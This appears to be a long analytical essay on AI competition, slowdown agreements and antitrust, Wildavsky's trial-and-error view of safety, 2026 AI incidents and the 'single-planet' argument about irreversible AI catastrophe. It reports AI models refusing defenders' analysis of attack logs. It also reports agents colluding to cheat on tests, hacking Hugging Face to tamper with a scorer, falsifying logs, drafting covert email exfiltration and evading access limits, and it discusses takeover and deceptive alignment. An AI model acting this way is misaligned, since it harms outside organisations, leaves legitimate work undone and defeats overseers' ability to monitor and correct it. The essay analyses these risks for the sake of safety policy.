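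A delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November seems at first to be a clearer test of whether competing firms supply too little safety. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and its protection against theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident had led to the delay. He promised to extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

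Techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October prospectus. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. The cost to the company is also uncertain. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a stock index was adding them that day, so funds that follow the index had to buy them. Meanwhile, WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

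Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards, an idea he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but suspects that some applicants say what Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to count, which makes its rivals hurry too. Still, recruits can see things that customers can't, so competition for staff may encourage some safety work that customers wouldn't reward.

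### Agreeing to slow down

By the summer of 2026, people worried about the race were asking for a way to slow everyone at once, and a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" was circulating by early August. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter who missed the chance to sign, attributes the race to market competition and the leading firms' need to pay off their debts. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most signatories wanted AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents expected, but feared a sudden acceleration far beyond that.

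Amodei took up the call on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments later seek a worldwide arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public while research continued at its usual speed. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little to prevent accidents during training.

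The race model shows why even selfish firms might want such an agreement, and why they might break it. In the first example, where two teams do not know their capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, it would double to 0.5. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to about 0.82 while the other kept to the agreement would get 0.54.

Firms therefore need a way to check on one another. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, and a company can admit them without any agreement with its rivals.

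An agreement between AI developers to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some kinds of agreement without examining their effects, including a bare promise to produce less. Such promises are usually meant to raise prices. If a court treated an agreement to slow down this way, a good safety reason would probably not save it. If the slowdown were part of a legitimate joint project, the court would instead weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

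The legal risk therefore depends heavily on the wording of an agreement. Developers that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables face much less risk than developers that promise to slow down together. A developer may also pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The law thus allows a firm to slow down alone, though it may fall behind its competitors, but could penalize the joint agreement that would keep it from falling behind.

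Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Officials were unenthusiastic. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, calls regulation combined with an exemption "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established firms from new rivals. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

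Kanter's answer fits some kinds of cooperation better than others. A 2014 government statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, and sharing warnings about a dangerous model behaviour looks similar. The statement did not cover agreements about how fast to develop products or when to release them. Companies do risk lawsuits, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new case against leading developers over an alleged agreement to slow progress.

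Amodei prefers regulation that binds every American frontier company, including those that refuse to cooperate. Dave Karpf welcomes rules but doubts that a man whose company is winning the race should write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

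The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would drive out young companies that cannot afford to comply. In the race model, fewer rivals would usually mean less danger. But they would also mean higher prices and fewer independent attempts to find safer methods, so a slowdown that protected the leading firms would lose some of the discovery that competition makes possible.

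## Trial and error, and the conditions under which it works

Hayek's competing firms and OpenAI's step-by-step releases both depend on people surviving failures and learning from them. Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning this way in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that people usually become safer by making errors and recovering from them. His argument holds for AI only if people can learn from AI failures as they learned from plane crashes.

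### Two strategies for safety

Under trial and error, people try something new, suffer some harm and correct the cause. Under what Wildavsky called trial without error, people may try something only if it is guaranteed to do no harm. He used the phrase in a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated. Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that people who must know beforehand how everything will turn out cannot do anything new. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

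Each rule belongs to a broader strategy, either anticipation or resilience. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes the book's definitions of both. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", which predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. A rule that forbids a drug until its maker proves it safe is an example of anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop a drug for a new disease shows resilience.

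*Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that a strategy of anticipation requires people to know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. A strategy of resilience requires less foresight but more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and good communications, that people can apply to problems nobody predicted. Aaron Wildavsky gave AIDS as an example in an interview with Michael Phillips, published in *Aaron Wildavsky*. Nobody foresaw the disease, so nobody could have prepared a remedy, but a thriving biotechnology industry could start looking for one.

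Wildavsky also thought that anticipation uses up those resources, because most feared dangers never arrive or turn out to be mild, and every precaution against them costs money that could have paid for something else. He summed this up as "richer is safer", citing the longer lives and fewer accidents of people in rich countries. This evidence is weaker than he supposed, because rich countries also have the most safety regulators, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of rules. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of the book, adds that people live longer partly because governments monitored public health more actively than Wildavsky's preferences seem to allow.

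### Why a ban leaves old dangers in place

A ban on a new product keeps people using the old one, which is also dangerous. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of the book, lists examples. If officials block nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood. If safety rules make air tickets more expensive, some travellers drive instead, which is more dangerous. Wildavsky's own favourite example was chlorine in drinking water. It forms small amounts of a substance that can cause cancer, but it prevents much worse diseases, so a rule against every cancer-causing substance would make water more dangerous.

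A ban on trials of a new technology can cause many more deaths than it prevents. For example, suppose an old technology kills 1,000 people a year. A new one would kill 1,100 a year during three years of trials, then 400 a year once its makers had corrected its faults. Over ten years, the old technology would kill 10,000 people and the new one 6,100, so banning the trials would result in 3,900 more deaths.

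Now suppose the trials also carry a small chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If that chance is above 0.39%, the ban saves lives on average. The argument for trials therefore holds only if there is a limit on how bad an error can be, or very good evidence that the worst errors are extremely unlikely.

Wildavsky believed that a whole system can be safe only if its parts take risks, which he called the rule of sacrifice. When one firm tries a bad method and fails, the others learn from it, and the economy copes better with the next danger. Short objected that this gives too little weight to fairness, because the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who gain from the lesson. Wildavsky acknowledged that he was mainly concerned with total benefits and harms. The objection matters more when the harm falls on outsiders, who did not agree to be part of the trial.

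### When Wildavsky accepted prevention

Wildavsky told Phillips that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when it will happen, and what to do about it without making things worse. Many public-health measures meet this test. According to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation in the book only when people can predict a change well and know how to respond. If they have only one kind of knowledge, he recommends relying more on resilience, since a badly aimed precaution may do more harm than good.

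In earlier writing, he allowed for prevention on different grounds, based on how bad the harm would be. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. We would then need, they wrote, to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They also worried that a society could exhaust itself guarding against imagined disasters, since there is no limit to how many it can imagine. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed a compromise in which people guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occur.

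The two tests give different results for AI. Nobody can say when or how AI systems might escape human control, and nobody has a proven remedy, so the danger fails the test based on knowledge. It could easily pass the test based on severity. Wildavsky's remarks on genetically engineered organisms suggest that he leaned toward the knowledge test by the time of the interview. Critics of the organisms agreed that serious harm was unlikely but feared that it could be very bad, and he thought it foolish to give up large, near-term benefits for that reason. Supporters of permissionless innovation can fairly claim him as an ally.

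However, Wildavsky supported his view of those organisms with their good record, saying that nobody had even caught a cold from such work in all the years it had been done. AI developers could not say anything similar after the summer of 2026. The 1979 letter also contains a warning that applies to AI. Wildavsky wanted a country to have many sources of energy so that one failure could not ruin it, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. Likewise, if most of an economy ran on two or three AI models, one hidden fault could cause failures in many places at once.

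Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, apply Wildavsky's ideas to new technologies, including AI. They want governments to rely less on predicting harms and more on preparing to recover from them. This includes monitoring products after approval, being able to recall them, building in kill switches and requiring firms to show they could pay for damage. They think the case for prevention is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. Most of their measures must be in place before anything goes wrong, so a society that wants to rely on resilience still has to plan for it.

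### Five conditions for learning from failure

Wildavsky did not draw up a list of the conditions under which people learn from failure, but his argument relies on at least five.

1. The harm is bounded, so that enough people and institutions survive to use the lesson. Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses". He also noted that backups protect a system only if one part can fail without taking its backup down with it.
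2. Somebody notices the harm. Resilience deals with dangers after they have appeared, so it offers no protection against damage that nobody sees.
3. Somebody traces the cause. Otherwise people may correct the wrong thing and believe that they are safe.
4. The lesson spreads to everyone who could repeat the mistake, including competitors.
5. The correction comes before the next, larger trial. A lesson that takes two years to learn is of little help if the risk grows tenfold in one.

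Most of these conditions are matters of degree. They also depend on one another, since people must notice a harm before they can trace its cause, and a firm that has traced the cause may still keep it secret.

### Civil aviation

Flying meets these conditions unusually well. A crash kills hundreds of people at most and is almost impossible to overlook. Flight recorders and wreckage help investigators find the cause, and most accidents involve a type of aircraft or procedure that other airlines also use, so the lesson is worth passing on.

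The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, shows how trial and error works and how it can go wrong. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its fleet, and engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of. The Comets flew again in March, although nobody had found the real cause, and in April another broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

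Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights. The cabin split open from metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated stress. De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the aircraft entered service, but it had first put the same test cabin under very high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue and the result misleading. As Wildavsky might have expected, flights with passengers exposed a fault that the builder's tests and official approval had both missed. Once investigators published the cause, Boeing and other rivals could use the lesson in their own jets.

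Lessons don't always spread by themselves, even when competitors have good reason to want them. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and nearly flew into a hill. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made almost the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. The American aviation regulator then paid for a confidential system through which pilots and controllers could report mistakes. NASA ran it because pilots were unlikely to confess to the regulator, which could punish them.

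Governments organised a great deal of aviation's learning. They agreed on international rules under which investigators look for the causes of accidents without assigning blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence from companies, but it can only recommend changes, not write safety rules. Private firms still did much of the work. Manufacturers redesigned their aircraft, and airlines retrained their pilots. Aviation is therefore good evidence that trial and error works, but much weaker evidence that a market can run it without public help.

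Even this system sometimes corrects a fault too late. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed in October 2018, investigators soon suspected its automatic flight controls. Regulators let the other aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and in March 2019 another crashed for much the same reason.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows what can happen when harm is slow to appear. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The first visible harm came in 1924, when five workers died after making the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee had only a few months to study garage workers and drivers. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban but recommended more research. For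 decades afterwards, industry-funded scientists did most of that research.

Factories became more careful because workers were visibly dying. The harm to everyone else was much harder to notice, because small doses of lead lowered children's intelligence without making them look ill. Almost every child breathed some exhaust, so researchers had few unexposed children for comparison, and lead also came from old paint and water pipes. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published strong evidence that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. By then American regulators had started to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the devices that clean exhaust gases. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

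Neither the market nor the first official review caught the harm from leaded gasoline in time. Drivers got a smoother engine and had no reason to change fuel, and the review's study lasted only a few months, too short to show the effects of decades of exposure. Wildavsky could reply that nobody could have proved the harm in 1923, and that requiring certainty about safety would also have blocked many harmless products. That is true, but a small trial with long monitoring would have exposed far fewer children than worldwide sales did.

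### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers had several failures to learn from in 2026. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

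The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI discovered an attack on its own systems on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it realised a day later that both companies were investigating the same incident, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

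Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged messages to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

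The damage was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security. The damage may have stayed limited partly because of the agents' aims. Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick or tamper with the scorer. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm.

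Hugging Face's response to the attack gives some support to Wildavsky's preference for variety. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that staff first asked two Anthropic models to analyse the records of the attack, but both refused because the records contained real attack commands. The safeguard against attackers had hindered the defenders, who solved the problem by switching to a competing model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had no such restriction.

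Detection was much weaker than containment. OpenAI discovered the attack about seven weeks after the first sightings in late May, and the victim noticed it before OpenAI did. Later disclosures suggest that this delay was not unusual. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported on incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

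OpenAI traced part of the cause to its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, according to The Next Web. But METR and Redwood could examine only the agents' behaviour, mostly during a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned corrections. METR has since called for fuller independent inquiries into whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has. The law provides that access in aviation, whereas METR depended on OpenAI's permission.

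A correction can also create a new fault. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour might come from training models to resist "prompt injections", hidden instructions that hijack a model. If that is right, a safety measure produced a new danger, the kind of side effect Wildavsky expected from attempts to remove one risk at a time.

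Other companies learned from the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly. Axios reports that in the weeks after it, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, and the faulty tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of the failures across the industry came from configuration errors, in which developers told models they were working in a simulation but left them a route to the real internet.

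OpenAI then began to disclose incidents more regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework in September. The public record may still be far from complete. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. Inc. Russia reports that the suit refers to at least 80 incidents, including some involving Australian government websites, and alleges that most of the intrusions into other organisations had never become public. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, objects that the suit singles it out for a problem the whole industry faces.

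### Warnings that arrived late

An optimist can say that trial and error worked. The failures were alarming but survivable, and they happened during tests, before criminals could use the same techniques widely. Companies also changed their practices. Besides pausing some training, OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely, Fortune reports. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI also set up a round-the-clock response team and agreed to let METR and three other organisations study its internal systems. OpenAI can still withhold some material from them, and one of the four, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

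A pessimist can point to September, when another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. This came less than a month after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack and the changes it was making. Companies also kept building more capable systems, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, each correction probably has less time to take effect before the next trial.

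Counting incidents cannot settle this disagreement, because a company that starts looking harder will find more of them even if its agents are behaving better. The time between an incident and its discovery is a better measure of learning, and by that measure the evidence is mixed. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within days, but the critical incidents it reported in October had taken months to come out.

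More capable agents could also make failures harder to notice. In more than 7% of the records that Greenblatt and his colleagues examined, agents had deliberately falsified what the record showed after a command. All the examples the investigators saw were simple tests that a reader could easily spot. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their actions later. They changed some logs, but the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the original records the inquiry relied on.

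## The argument that one planet leaves no room for trial and error

After the AI failures of 2026, people could investigate and try again. Some writers expect a later failure that nobody will be able to correct, and they argue that people must find its causes before it happens. When someone turns this into a case for government control, the reasoning has six steps:

1. Some AI failures could be irreversible catastrophes.
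2. Trial and error teaches only those who survive the error.
3. Markets find safety by trial and error.
4. So nobody can rely on markets to prevent these failures.
5. Directed testing, meaning safety tests whose aims, methods or pass marks a government sets, can find the dangers beforehand.
6. So directed testing should decide which systems developers may build and release.

This reasoning can be called the "single-planet argument" because humanity has no second planet on which to apply the lessons of a failure. Hardly anyone defends all six steps in one place. The best-known writers on the subject defend the first two steps, and the most forceful of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, denies that tests can find the danger beforehand.

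### Where the premises come from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft affects one person, who can recover, while a genocide can destroy a people but leaves the rest of humanity alive. An existential risk threatens to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. People learned to manage epidemics, car crashes and hostile neighbours by living through many of them. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He added that protection against such risks benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so markets may supply too little of it.

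The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar point in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). People had many accidents with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher and the fire brigade. He thinks that with technologies as powerful as nuclear weapons and advanced AI, people need to plan ahead and get things right the first time.

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplied the usual terms for this argument, including "first critical try", which means the first time people run an AI system that could kill everyone if something went wrong. In his 2022 MIRI essay, *AGI Ruin*, he thinks people might manage alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Science normally works this way. For decades, for example, most neural networks used a function called the sigmoid, until researchers discovered that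 a simpler function worked better. Yudkowsky expects that the best alignment methods are also simple, but that nobody will know them in time.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, quoted in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, divides AI development into "Before", when a system is not yet powerful enough to kill the researchers, and "After", when it is. Researchers have to align the system Before, and the alignment must then hold in the very different conditions After.

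A mechanism for correcting mistakes may not help if a mistake disables it. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, an American spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, a shutdown switch for AI would be useless if the fault that made people want to use it had also broken it.

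A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* points out that a critical try differs from a deadline. An asteroid heading for Earth sets a deadline, but if people have enough time, they can try to deflect it, watch the result and try again. Launching a superintelligence is a critical try because the system could prevent another attempt, but it has no fixed deadline, since the system won't exist until somebody builds it.

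### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Even a small risk of catastrophe adds up if people keep taking it. Suppose developers release 50 frontier models, and each release has an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, which leaves about a 39.5% chance that at least one does.

If developers learn so much from each release that the next is only half as dangerous, the chances of ruin are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total risk is about 2%. If each release is only 5% less dangerous than the last, the total risk is about 17%. If the models' growing power makes each release 5% more dangerous than the last, despite what developers learn, the total risk rises to about 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on whether developers learn fast enough to offset the models'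 growing power.

Steady halving also depends on practice reducing every kind of danger. For example, a very powerful system might have a 10% chance of causing ruin if nobody had practised on weaker ones. Half of that chance might come from faults that weaker systems also have, and half from faults that appear only when a system could overpower people. Practice could then remove nearly all of the danger from the shared faults, but the total would never fall below 5%. Most of the dispute over the single-planet argument is about how much of the danger weaker systems can reveal.

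A clean record cannot settle whether releasing AI systems risks ruin. If each release had a 1% chance of causing ruin, people would still have a 60% chance of getting through 50 releases unharmed, and they might well conclude that the critics had been wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance was below 1% would take about 300 safe releases of similar systems.

A reasonable standard would be much stricter than 1%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Confirming such a low risk from the track record alone would take about 30 million safe releases, so developers would need some other reason to believe a system was safe.

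### Whether an AI failure could be irreversible

Many people reject the first premise. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing. Lawfare's reviewer calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and says they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

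Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give more detailed reasons for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations change their habits slowly. They also argue that nobody will give a system important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones. If a system badly misunderstood its instructions, people would therefore find out while it could do little damage.

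This describes a careful hospital or bank better than it describes the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without anyone deciding to trust them with access. A system hiding its aims might also perform well on less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is stronger, since an AI that controls little of the economy has fewer ways to do lasting harm.

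Misuse could also cause such a catastrophe, even if no AI system had aims of its own. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists, but if one does, very capable AI could find it sooner. He imagines users like the members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and made the nerve gas sarin. The cult had limited success, partly because its members lacked competence that AI could supply.

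Irreversibility alone is no reason for alarm. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, because the water might contain deadly poison. People drink anyway because the chance is tiny. The first premise therefore supports the rest of the argument only if it means that an irreversible AI catastrophe is likely enough to matter.

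Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He concludes that those who want to dismiss the danger need much stronger proof than those who want to discuss it. This rule is sensible, but without some minimum standard of evidence, anyone could use it to block any project by imagining a large enough disaster, which was Wildavsky's fear.

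Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, shift the burden of proof in a more useful way by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They describe four main possibilities. Science may never produce extremely powerful AI, or people may ban it. If it arrives, its goals may let humanity live, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would not. Humanity is destroyed only if none of these happens.

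Suppose each possibility has an 80% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. To meet Price's standard of one in 10 million, each would need a 98.2% chance. These inputs are also invented, and the result depends on the list, since adding a fifth way to survive lowers the figure. But sceptics who use this method have to explain what they are counting on, and few people would be 98% sure of even one item on the list.

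### What weaker systems can teach

The second premise, that only survivors learn, is hard to deny. The usual objection is that people will survive the failures of weaker AI systems and can study those failures to prepare for the critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says they can learn from earlier experiments.

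Christiano notes that researchers can already build small models that show alignment failures, and he thinks they can study in advance whether a model pretends to be better behaved than it is. Developers also train systems continuously as their abilities grow, so no method has to keep working through a sudden leap from very weak systems to very strong ones. He expects AI systems to speed up safety research well before any of them could overpower humanity. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long while waiting for its chance, because training favours systems that do impressive things.

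People sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised in similar but less dangerous conditions. The Apollo 10 crew rehearsed everything except the landing two months before Apollo 11.

Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people learn from weaker systems. He asks whether they learn enough, citing Mars Observer, an $813 million probe. NASA had experience from earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing and an excellent grasp of the physics. It lost contact with the probe after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked slowly into the pipes for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced such a long period of weightlessness.

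NASA ran both the mission that succeeded and the one that failed, so neither example can show which of them AI will resemble. Yudkowsky thinks AI is much harder than either, however skilled the engineers, because experiments on weaker AI may not show how a stronger AI would act. The experiments are safe because the weaker AI could not win a fight with humanity, but a system that reasons well will know this and may behave well until it could win. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars can't show whether he would steal a billion, because he may repay the ten in the hope of getting the billion.

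Several readers of the essay thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. One commenter on *Irretrievability* writes that the disagreement must be about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that Yudkowsky's historical examples cannot quantify this. This seems right. Nobody on either side has measured how far a lesson from one generation of models holds several generations later. Developers could try by fixing a fault in an older model and checking whether the same fix works on each newer one.

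The incidents of 2026 give Christiano some support. Sam Marks, another researcher quoted in the same comments, had suggested that AI systems might start deceiving people before they were good at it, which would give people chances to practise dealing with it. OpenAI's agents did falsify records that year, clumsily enough for investigators to notice. But investigators can count only the deceptions they catch, which is the problem Karnofsky described.

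An early attempt to seize power could also serve as a warning. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* says that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway because it expected stronger rivals to appear later, and that people would learn a great deal from stopping it. It adds that this would still not show how a system would behave with a 95% chance of winning.

Nielsen considers a broader version of the objection, that capability and safety develop together and people fix problems as they arise. For example, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. For every case like leaded petrol, he says, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects this method to work well for AI in the short term. But it needs capability to grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt,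 and even experts can misjudge what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Engineers usually solve a problem because their product fails until they do. But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. If he is right, people can still learn from trial and error, but a company can do good business without doing so. This weakens the argument as a claim about what people can learn, but strengthens it as a claim about what companies will learn under market pressure.

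People might also avoid the critical try altogether. Carlsmith defines it as the first point at which AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if it tried. He would like to keep any single system from ever gaining that advantage by keeping power spread out and defences strong. Competition may help, since it is harder for one system to take over when several others are comparable to it than when it is the sole leader.

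Carlsmith doubts that this would be enough. People might need other superintelligent agents to restrain one, and those agents could overpower humanity if they worked together. They might do so even without cooperating. If one agent escaped and another followed six months later, people could deal with each in turn, but several escapes within a few days might be too many. He thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of agents will probably eventually be able to overpower humanity by working together.

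### Firms and governments as testers

Competing firms can look for dangers in the laboratory, just as a government can. The third premise, that markets find safety by trial and error, is therefore false if it means that firms release products and wait for accidents. Aircraft makers load a test wing until it breaks before the aircraft carries passengers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and Anthropic restricted Mythos although no federal rule required it to.

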